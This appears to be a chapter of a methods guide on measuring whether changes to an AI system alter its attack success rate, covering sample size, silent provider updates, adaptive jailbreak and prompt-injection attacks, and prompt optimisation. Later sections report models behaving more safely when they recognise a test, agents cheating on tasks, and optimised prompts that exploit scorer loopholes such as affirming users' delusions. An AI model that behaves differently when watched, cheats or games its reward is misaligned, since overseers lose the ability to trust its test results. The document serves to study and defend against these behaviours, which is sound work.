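Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how using fewer templates affects the variation in scores on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths question from a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, ten variants each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the target score only 51% of the time. About three-quarters of the variance was between templates, so going from five variants per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

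Clustering can be weaker than this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, Qiu found that ρ was typically about 0.03 for tasks from the same code repository. Neither figure comes from attack tests, so a team should estimate ρ from its own first run. Results from different attacks on the same seed may be less correlated than results from variants of a maths question, since one attack can succeed where another fails.

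When comparing two systems, the design effect depends on the ρ of the differences between their results, not the ρ of either system's results. If the 400 prompts in the worked example had come from 40 seeds with ten attacks each, and ρ for the differences were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7 and the standard error would rise from 1.03 to 1.98 points. The 95% interval would then run from about −2.1 to 5.6 points. The exact test would no longer be valid, because it assumes that the 17 changed verdicts are independent.

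Even a small ρ can greatly increase the number of questions needed when the groups are large. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair, ρ was 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

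The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole seeds. The team draws seeds at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts made from each one, and calculates the difference from those prompts. Kaplan does this with questions that each have six paraphrases. The method needs a reasonable number of seeds because it estimates the variation between seeds only from those in the sample. In Qiu's tests, intervals from such a bootstrap covered the target 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten, and they never covered it when all the tasks came from one repository.

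When there are few seeds, Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to at least 93% for the average success rate of single responses, but coverage for the any-of-16 rate still fell as low as 76%. A team that reports an any-of-*K* ASR from a few seeds should therefore treat its interval as too narrow even after the correction.

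### Several comparisons at once

If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, a team that tests 11 hazards separately at the 5% level has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a hazard needs a *p*-value below 0.0045. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

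These corrections make real losses easier to miss. Under Bonferroni, each of the 11 tests would need about 1.7 times as many prompts to keep the same chance of detecting a given change. Kotawala puts the figure at 2.1 for 40 comparisons. In a safety test, a missed loss may well be worse than a false alarm. A sensible compromise is to name one overall comparison in advance as the main test, and to treat an uncorrected result for a single hazard as a reason to retest that hazard on fresh prompts.

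Checking the results repeatedly is also a form of multiple comparison. If the team responds to the *p*-value of 0.14 by adding 100 prompts at a time until the result is significant, its chance of a false alarm will eventually be much higher than 5%. Some statistical methods allow a team to check as often as it likes, but in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro analysis such a method needed about 2.15 times as many questions. Fixing the number of prompts in advance usually requires fewer prompts.

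### Repeating the training or the optimisation

Testing on more prompts measures one fine-tuned model or one optimised prompt more precisely, but it does not show what the same procedure would produce if run again. Fine-tuning depends on a random seed that affects, for example, the order of the training examples. An optimiser that samples tasks and asks a model for revisions can also produce a different final prompt on each run.

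The effect of the random seed used in training varies. Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a new random seed, and each pair of results agreed within its intervals. Wang compared models trained with different random seeds on two tests. Significant differences were more common than chance would produce on one test and less common on the other.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model three times on the same data, and the ASR rises by 1, 2 and 6 points. The average rise is 3 points, with a 95% interval across the three runs of about −3.6 to 9.6. Testing each model on ten times as many prompts would hardly narrow that interval if most of the variation comes from training. To claim that fine-tuning on this data weakens its safeguards, the team needs several runs and should treat each as one observation. If it only wants to ship one particular model, it needs to test only that model, however many it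 trains. Selecting the worst of many optimiser steps creates a separate bias.

### Choosing the sample size

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running several trials per question, using a power analysis to choose the number of questions, and reporting standard errors or intervals with every result. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It does not cover tests of safeguards, but the same statistics apply to them.

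A power analysis for a paired test needs two numbers. One is δ, the smallest true change in ASR that the team wants to detect. The other is *d*, the share of prompts whose verdict will differ between the old and new systems. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level, Kotawala's formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²)/δ²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The table gives rounded results for independent prompts with one response from each system.

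| True change in ASR | 5% of verdicts differ | 10% differ | 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |
| 10 points | impossible | 70 | 150 |

Detecting a change half as large requires about four times as many prompts. The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low, because the formula is an approximation that is less accurate when only a few verdicts differ.

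The team cannot know *d* before building the new system, but the noise floor gives a rough minimum. If 3% of verdicts change between two runs of the old system, at least about that many will probably differ between the old and new systems, and it would be prudent to plan for two or three times as many. Wang's rule of thumb is that *d* − δ², the variance of the paired difference, is often close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one system's success rate. For an ASR of 8%, this gives about 7%.

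Three of the five sample-size calculators and formulas that Kotawala examined give the size of each group in an unpaired test. Users who then multiply that size by one minus the correlation, a common adjustment for pairing, get about half the number of prompts they need. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, they would get 515 prompts instead of the correct 1,028.

The 400-prompt test was too small to reliably detect the 1.75-point change it found. With 4.25% of verdicts differing, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 2.9 points, and it would have needed about 1,080 prompts to have the same chance of detecting a change of 1.75 points. If several prompts come from the same seed, the team has to multiply the number of prompts in the table by the design effect. For example, to detect a 2-point change when 10% of verdicts differ, the team needs 1,950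 seeds with one attack each. With ten attacks per seed and a ρ of 0.3, it needs about 7,200 prompts but only 720 seeds, which takes more computing time but far less writing.

Many teams will be unable to do either, and should calculate what size of change their test can detect. A true change must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. Kaplan's test used only 35 harmful requests, so the smallest change it could detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the models compared. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, one model refused 79% of those requests instead of 87%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

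## Measuring again after the change

When the new system is ready, the team should test it alongside the old one. If the team compares the new system only with the stored baseline, it is assuming that nothing else has changed since the baseline was measured. Rerunning the old system tests that assumption.

### Rerunning the old system

Suppose a team measures an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% for its old system prompt in March. In June, it measures 13% for its new prompt and 12% when it reruns the old one. Under the same conditions, the two prompts differ by only one percentage point. The other four points of the increase arose between March and June, and the noise floor shows whether chance could explain them.

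The test program should send each attacked prompt to both the old and the new system, in random order and a few seconds apart. If the team tests the old system on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the update will look like an effect of the new prompt. When both systems are tested together, an update reaches them at the same moment. Timestamps also let the team check whether results shifted partway through the run.

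Both systems should have the same settings apart from the change, and the judge should score their responses in one shuffled batch that doesn't show which system wrote each response.

If the provider has retired the model, the team can measure the new prompt's effect on the replacement model by running both the old and new prompts on it. To estimate the effect of replacing the model, the team has to use the current judge to score the retired model's stored responses to the old prompt and the replacement's responses to the same prompt, then compare the scores.

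### Changes on the provider's side

Abrupt changes in hosted models are common enough to plan for. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a team that recorded only the name could have measured its old prompt on one model and its new prompt on another. Only five of the nine documented names that customers could pin to a fixed version. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. Even a pinned version can still behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

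In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 hosted endpoints (a given model at a given provider). They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing changes, so they flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, an average rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. If changes occur at random at the average rate, an endpoint has about a one-in-five chance of changing during a three-month project.

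None of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted confirmed a change. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a shift in these probabilities may not affect the ASR. It is still a good way to flag possible changes, because hourly checks would cost about 14 US cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Most endpoints do not return the probabilities it needs, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text.

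In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate causes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching bug and the instruction to be brief. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, and the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions. A customer who rewrote their own instructions to Claude Code during those weeks could easily have blamed the rewrite. Rerunning the old instructions would probably have shown the same decline, if the test included the conditions that triggered it.

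An update can also make a change look better than it is. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists increased refusals of previously supported requests among the effects of silent updates. More refusals usually mean a lower ASR, and a team might credit its new prompt for the drop.

The judge can change between measurements too. Perspective API, a hosted tool that rates the toxicity of text, changed after researchers had used it to rank language models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring the same outputs gave lower toxicity scores. A newer model scored with the updated tool would therefore look less toxic than an older model judged by its published scores, even if both had written identical text.

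The direction of the shift is hard to predict with language-model judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of judge versions on student essays. Severity changed in all five pairs, and the direction varied even within one model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends trying a new judge on a frozen set of responses before using it. If the new judge only scores higher or lower than the old one, the team can recalibrate its scores. If it ranks the responses differently, the team has to rescore the old responses. If its scores no longer distinguish between responses, the team should not use it.

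### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Replaying the stored attacks is necessary because it tests both systems on the same prompts and shows which attacks have started or stopped working. But an attacker who fails with one prompt will try another, and a replay does not include that second attempt.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences with stored prompts that worked on earlier models. For each of 12 well-known defences, the researchers chose an attack they thought likely to work, and they broke all 12 fully or substantially.

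*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures how much more often prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, succeeds when the attack is adapted to the defence. For each defence, the researchers compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3 4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks had an ASR of up to 50% against adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, so the adaptive rates probably overstate the risk on ordinary requests.

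Ordinary prompt optimisers can also search for attacks. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to harmful requests and raised Qwen 3 8B's average danger score from 0.09 to 0.79, where 1 is the most dangerous. A judge's score guided the search, so part of the rise may come from responses that the judge scored wrongly, but such errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

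*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack success rate rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack, even against models trained to resist such attacks. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained. Most tests involved small models doing simple classification, such as detecting spam, so the exact trade-off may not apply to a large assistant.

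A single ASR therefore describes one level of attacker effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for reporting risk as a function of the attacker's computing power. A team can approximate this by measuring both systems at, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 model calls per request.

### Developing attacks against both systems

To see how well the new system resists an attacker who adapts to it, the team can develop one set of attacks against the old system and another against the new one, then test both sets on both systems. This gives four success rates. The table uses invented figures to show some likely patterns.

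| Developed against old, tested on old | Developed against old, tested on new | Developed against new, tested on old | Developed against new, tested on new | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 12% | The new system is more robust, even when the attacker adapts. |
| 30% | 8% | 10% | 32% | The new system resists only the old attacks. |
| 30% | 29% | 12% | 45% | The new system has a new weakness that the old attacks miss. |
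| 30% | 42% | 31% | 44% | The new system is weaker against both sets. |
| 30% | 29% | 30% | 31% | Robustness has hardly changed. |

In the second row, an attacker who adapts to each system succeeds 30% of the time against the old one and 32% of the time against the new one. A replay alone would suggest that the attack success rate had fallen from 30% to 8%. The change has forced attackers to find new prompts, which may delay them, but it has not made their search less successful.

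The four rates also show how much more often an attack succeeds on the system it was developed against. The team adds the two rates for matching systems, subtracts the other two and halves the result. This gives (30 + 32 − 8 − 10)/2, or 22 points, in the second row and only 3.5 in the first. The attacks in the first row therefore transfer well, and a replay would have been a fair guide.

The comparison is fair only if both searches use the same seed prompts, attack program, starting material, stopping rule and maximum number of calls per request. A team that searches for a week against the old system and an afternoon against the new one will probably conclude that the new one is safer, even if it isn't. Repeating the search on the old system now is also better than reusing the baseline search, because the models that help write attacks improve over time.

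The team should calculate all four rates from fresh responses, because some attacks will have worked during the search only by luck.

Searches also vary from one run to the next. Running two separate searches against the old system shows how large a difference can arise when the system has not changed. Searching is expensive, so many teams will have to use a small set of seeds. With 50 seeds, and different results for the two systems on 30% of them, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 20 points and will often miss smaller changes.

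### How a baseline set wears out

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". This score becomes less informative once people use the test's failures to improve the system, because it then partly measures how well the system fits those cases.

The sealed prompts, which nobody working on the change has seen, show how far the improvement extends. Suppose the team gets the following results.

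| Prompts | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Development prompts | 20% | 4% |
| Sealed seeds, with attack types used in development | 20% | 9% |
| Sealed seeds, with attack types absent from development | 20% | 19% |

The ASR falls by 16 points on the development prompts, but by only 11 on new requests with familiar types of attack. The other five points probably come from fitting the particular requests in the development prompts. Against unfamiliar types of attack, the ASR falls by one point, which may be noise. The change has taught the system to resist certain types of attack, so the team should not describe it as a general gain in robustness. The study of prompt injection defences similarly found that models trained on too narrow a range of attacks remained brittle.

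Prompts that have already been used are still worth rerunning. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a persistent regression set and on a fresh one. The persistent set shows whether old failures have returned, and the fresh set gives a better estimate of how the system will handle requests nobody has tried.

The sealed part also becomes less reliable when it is reused, even if nobody reads it. Suppose a team tests ten candidate prompts on 400 sealed prompts and ships the one with the lowest ASR. If all ten are equally robust, and 12 verdicts change between two runs of the same system, the winner's measured ASR will be about 0.9 percentage points too low on average. To avoid this, the team should choose a candidate on the development part and use the sealed part once, to test the winner.

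Once engineers have studied the failures on sealed prompts, those prompts belong in the development part and the team has to write new ones. The new prompts have no baseline, so the team has to run them on both the old and new systems, which is another reason to keep the old one available. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating tests and private prompts to discourage providers from optimising for a known set, but they expect these measures only to reduce the problem.

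### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave more carefully when a prompt looks like a test. If it does so equally before and after the change, the comparison is still informative. The comparison can be misleading if the change affects how often the model recognises a test, or how it behaves when it does.

Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time when the model recognises a test and 20% of the time when it does not. If it recognises 20% of the test prompts, the measured ASR is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. If fine-tuning raises recognition to 60%, the measured ASR falls to 11%. Real attackers, whose messages the model does not take for tests, still succeed 20% of the time, and a larger test would show the same six-point fall.

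Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These scores don't measure how often models think about tests unprompted.

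Training can unintentionally change how often a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant only to improve its capabilities. During later training, a broader category, reasoning about grading or oversight, rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in one test and fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in another, where misbehaviour also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for better reasons or had stopped writing these thoughts down.

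Smaller models show a related effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the models' scores at detecting tests by 0.05 to 0.17. They may do much of this by recognising the format of a benchmark, since several models did no better than chance when format no longer revealed the answer.

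A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%, so the models may have been reacting to any reminder that the response mattered.

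A small experiment in November 2026 suggested that this sensitivity can differ sharply between successive versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude a task that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered the cheating rate from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. The newer model therefore cheated 23 points less than the older one without the line and 46 points less with it, so a test that both models recognised as a test would have doubled the apparent improvement. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

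Developers have started to measure whether models recognise that they are being tested, but the effect of this recognition on test results is less clear. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model look safer, or by how much.

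A team can check its own systems by making three versions of some test prompts, each with a different added line: a statement that the request is a test, a statement that it is real, or a neutral sentence of similar length. Both the old and the new system should answer all three versions. If the test line lowers the new system's ASR much more than the old one's, while the other two lines affect both systems about equally, the change has probably made the model more sensitive to tests. The team should then be wary of any improvement measured on prompts that look artificial.

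It can also make the test look more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off at a certain point, and has a candidate model write the next reply. Estimates of how often models recognise a test were much closer to production estimates with this method than with others. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. A smaller firm would have far fewer, and few of them would contain attacks, so this can supplement a set of hostile prompts but not replace it.

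*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) considers whether a model improved after training only because it had become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used production data, which makes that explanation less likely, but the paper says recognition may still have contributed.

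## What prompt optimisation does to measured robustness

Two experiments by Zhao and colleagues used the same optimiser, model and harmful requests, and differed only in the score that the optimiser was set to raise. Attacks became less successful in one experiment and more than three times as successful in the other.

### The choice of score

The researchers used TextGrad, an optimiser in which a language model criticises the system's responses and revises the prompt to meet the criticism. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and revised the prompt, which began as "You are a helpful assistant." In each of 50 steps, TextGrad received ten requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with the responses and their scores. The researchers then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 300 other HarmBench requests. These had no jailbreak added, so this ASR is the unsafe rate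 on seed prompts.

| Score to be raised | ASR before | Highest ASR during optimisation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| A second helpfulness score | 8% | 24% | +16 |

All three scores came from reward models, which are trained to rate responses. The first two came from one model that rates helpfulness and correctness separately. Zhao and colleagues think that its helpfulness rating also rewards harmlessness. In the experiment that used this rating, the optimiser added instructions to put safety first and refuse harmful requests right after processing the first batch. The other two scores were chosen to separate usefulness from safety, so they probably gave the optimiser less incentive to keep the system cautious.

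This explanation fits all three results, but the paper reports only one run with each score, and the two reward models differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to score a good refusal and a compliant response to the same harmful request, which a team can do with its own metric before optimising anything. If compliance scores higher, every harmful request in the development set will favour prompts that make the model comply. A metric such as the share of invoice totals read correctly rewards neither refusal nor compliance, so optimising for it may strengthen or weaken safeguards by chance.

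Corrupted feedback generally did more damage than harmful requests alone, so a team should also control who can alter the scores and data that its optimiser uses.

Optimising a system for a flawed score can produce bad behaviour even if nobody has tampered with the score. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran the GEPA optimiser on three tasks whose scores had known loopholes. One score rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user was inclined to trust AI. Optimisation generally made the model exploit the loopholes more often, and the new prompts often described how to exploit them in plain words. When the researchers had another model delete those lines, exploitation fell and performance on the real goal rose.

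In most of these runs, Biddulph and Carroll had asked the optimiser to look for such tricks, so its prompts may have stated them more openly than usual. Reading the new prompt is still one of the easiest checks. A team should look for any instruction to please the scorer, avoid refusing or treat some users differently.

### The bias of taking the worst step

Zhao and colleagues measure the change in ASR as

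ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀,

where ASR₀ is the rate for the starting prompt and the others are the rates after each step. They take the maximum because there is no standard number of steps, and a team might stop at any of them. That is a sensible way to be cautious, but it compares one reading with the highest of 50, so it tends to show a rise even when nothing has changed.

If the true rate stays at 7% and each prompt is tested on 300 independent requests, each reading has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent readings is, on average, about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, so chance alone would add about 3 points to it. Chance would add about 2 points over ten steps and 4 over 200, so a longer optimisation would look more dangerous even if it did no more harm. Testing each prompt on 1,000 requests would reduce the bias over 50 steps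 to just under 2 points.

Real steps are not independent, for two reasons that have opposite effects on the bias. First, all the prompts are tested on the same 300 requests. If the sample happens to contain many requests that succeed easily, the first reading and all the later ones are too high by similar amounts, and most of this error cancels out. This makes the bias smaller than 3 points. Second, each prompt is a revision of the one before, so an accidental change of wording that weakens the safeguards can persist for many steps, and other changes can add to it. The maximum is then the peak of that drift, which may be well above 3 points.

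The rises of 16 and 18 points are much too large for sampling error to explain. The fall of 2 points is stronger evidence than its size suggests, because the bias pushes towards a rise. If the highest later reading was 5%, all 50 later readings were below the initial 7%. However, those readings aren't independent, because they share their requests and much of their wording, and a 2-point difference is only about six of the 300 requests.

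Zhao and colleagues also report that the ASR rose from one step to the next in 49% of steps when they optimised helpfulness and in 59% (29 of 49) when they optimised correctness. A fair coin tossed 49 times would land heads at least 29 times in about one trial in eight. The size of the rise is far better evidence of harm than the number of upward steps.

The worst step may also produce a prompt that nobody would ship. A team normally keeps the final prompt or the one with the best score, and that prompt's ASR could be much lower than 27%. To decide whether to ship, the team needs the chosen prompt's ASR on sealed requests. If it also wants to judge how bad the worst step could have been, it needs a fair comparison, such as the highest ASR among 50 paraphrases of the starting prompt tested on the same requests.

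### Broken requirements and answers that end too soon

Optimisation can also damage requirements unrelated to attacks. In their preregistered study, Han and Kim ran three optimisers three times on each of three tasks, for a total of 27 runs. The optimisers were GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2, which proposes many instructions and learns from small trials which are likely to score well. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs; SQuAD 2.0, a reading test; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the new prompts.

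For the two question-answering tasks, the initial prompt required the system to respond with only a single JSON object (a structured format that software can read), keep its answer to at most 20 words, and decline if the text didn't contain the answer. On HotpotQA, the system also had to cite the paragraphs that supported its answer. The only score the optimisers received was the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The researchers checked the other requirements with ordinary code, which avoids judge error.

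Scores rose a great deal on both question-answering tasks and hardly changed on IFEval, where the initial prompt already scored about 91%. But on HotpotQA, net regression in valid citations ranged from 10.7 to 41.6 points, far above the noise floor of at most 0.7. By the rules Han and Kim fixed in advance, all three optimisers had damaged requirements they were not scored on.

The researchers then noticed that violations of different requirements rose and fell together, which suggested a single cause. The optimised prompts often made the model write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and the output limit was 200 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Many responses reached the limit before the answer began, and the scoring program counted each of those responses as violating every content requirement, including citations. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were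 responses without a readable answer. Across the two question-answering tasks, all 1,629 unreadable responses were exactly 200 tokens long.

Han and Kim ran the same HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else.

| HotpotQA result | Output limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
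| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

With the larger limit of 1,024 tokens, citations were slightly better than before optimisation, and MIPROv2 went from the lowest score of the three optimisers to the highest. At 200 tokens, the system seemed to have largely stopped declining questions it couldn't answer, but at 1,024 it declined them about as often as it had with the initial prompt, even though the optimisers had worked only with answerable questions. This is mildly encouraging for refusals, which development data also seldom covers, but no one was trying to persuade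 this system to answer when it should decline.

However, with the larger limit, between 26% and 62% of responses still broke the requirement to return only JSON by beginning with reasoning, compared with 2.7% for the initial prompt. Responses to the initial prompt usually broke the format rule too, but mostly by putting code marks around the object, which software can easily remove. Reasoning before the object will cause an error in any program that expects only JSON, but not in one that searches the response for a JSON object.

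The new prompts kept the key phrase of the requirement in 61 of 63 cases, but 27 of those 61 showed a regression, so searching for the phrase would not have revealed these regressions. The search could also have missed a new sentence that contradicted the requirement.

The study used only one model to do the tasks, and its analysis of the output limit was not part of the original plan. With so few runs, it could not have reliably detected a net regression smaller than about 15 points. It tested stated requirements, not attacks, so it does not show whether optimisation weakens safeguards.

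The same artefact can easily distort an attack test. If a new prompt makes the model reason first, 30% of the responses that would have been harmful might reach the token limit before the harmful part. An ASR of 20% would then fall to 14%, and the system would look safer only because its responses were cut off. A keyword judge can make the opposite mistake, because it counts an unfinished response with no refusal phrase as a successful attack. The team should report how many responses reached the limit with each prompt, and rerun both prompts with a larger limit if the shares differ. If the product has a limit of 200 tokens, the team should report the results at both limits, because those at 200 tokens describe what users will get.

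### Why two acceptance gates failed

Han and Kim also tried two simple gates to stop an optimiser from introducing violations of unscored requirements. A gate passed if it prevented at least half of the new violations and lowered the task score by no more than one point. Neither gate passed on the question-answering tasks.

The first gate ran after optimisation. It retested the three best candidates from each run on validation questions and accepted a candidate only if its net regression was zero or less on every requirement. If none passed, it kept the initial prompt. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 optimised candidates, which removed the whole gain in accuracy. On SQuAD 2.0, it kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and the average score was between 50% and 61%, compared with 72% to 78% without the gate.

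This gate did not allow for noise. With 150 to 200 validation items, a candidate could fail because of a single changed verdict. In three HotpotQA runs, even the initial prompt failed when the researchers retested it as a new candidate. The risk of rejecting an equally good prompt grows with the number of checks. If such a prompt has a 60% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it passes all four only 13% of the time. An acceptance margin avoids this by allowing a small loss.

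The gate also ran with the 200-token limit, so most of the violations it detected on HotpotQA came from truncated answers. It could only reject the prompts, whereas raising the limit would have kept the accuracy and removed most of the violations.

During optimisation, the second gate gave a score of zero to any response that broke a requirement and sent the optimiser a description of the violation. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA responses in strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but accuracy fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, the share rose from 64% to 78%, and accuracy fell by 14 points. New violations fell by between 28% and 69%, depending on the requirement, and in most cases by less than half.

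MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. That prompt broke the format rule in more than 90% of responses, so it scored close to zero under the gate. The researchers did not find out why MIPROv2 never adopted a better prompt. A team can at least avoid the poor starting point by first measuring the current prompt against every requirement. If the prompt fails a requirement almost every time, the team should fix the prompt or relax the check before using that requirement as a gate.

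These gates failed, but they were deliberately simple, and better ones might still work. One TextGrad run came close to succeeding. It removed over 90% of new violations and raised the score by 1.7 points, but the lower end of its confidence interval was −1.3 points, just beyond the permitted one-point loss.

### A small test with real attacks

imranahamed (2026), in *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, combined prompt optimisation with attacks on an agent, a model that uses tools such as email and a calendar. DSPy is a popular library of prompt optimisers, and AgentDojo tests an agent's resistance to prompt injection. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, five user tasks, one malicious goal and two attacks. It is far too small to settle anything, but it illustrates several ways to misread a result.

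Before optimisation, the agent completed none of the five tasks and resisted the harder attack 80% of the time. After optimisation with either of two methods, it resisted 60% of the time. With five tasks, this 20-point drop is a difference of one task, though the original post described it as real.

Before its prompt is optimised, an agent may call the wrong tool, or none, and so never read the attacker's instructions. Its resistance then shows little about its safeguards. If resistance is measured only on tasks that the agent can complete without an attack, an agent that completes none has no baseline. The simplest hand-written prompt that makes the agent work would be a better starting point.

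The original post also ranked BootstrapFewShot, which adds worked examples to the prompt, above MIPROv2 because it had higher task success and resistance under the weaker attack. After repeating the experiment with two more random seeds, imranahamed published a correction at the top of the post. The ranking did not hold across the three seeds, as BootstrapFewShot had the lowest average resistance to the harder attack, at 60% (9 of 15 attacks resisted), while MIPROv2 and GEPA tied at 73% (11 of 15). Each set of 15 attacks covered the same five tasks.

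The agents optimised by all three optimisers still had lower resistance than the unoptimised agent's 80%, a result imranahamed calls suggestive. A paired test would need roughly ten times as many tasks to reliably detect a 20-point drop.

Optimisation had a more favourable result against the weaker attack, where BootstrapFewShot raised task success from 0% to 60% and the agent still resisted every time. A team that tested only that attack would have concluded that optimisation did not reduce robustness.

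### Sensitivity to typos and rewording

Optimisation may also change how well a system handles ordinary variations in wording. In an early test, *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) altered the inputs to GPT-3.5 Turbo in nine ways, including typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Across six classification datasets, hand-written prompts averaged 72.9% accuracy on the altered inputs, while prompts from EvoPrompt, an optimiser that combines and mutates prompts, averaged 50.4%.

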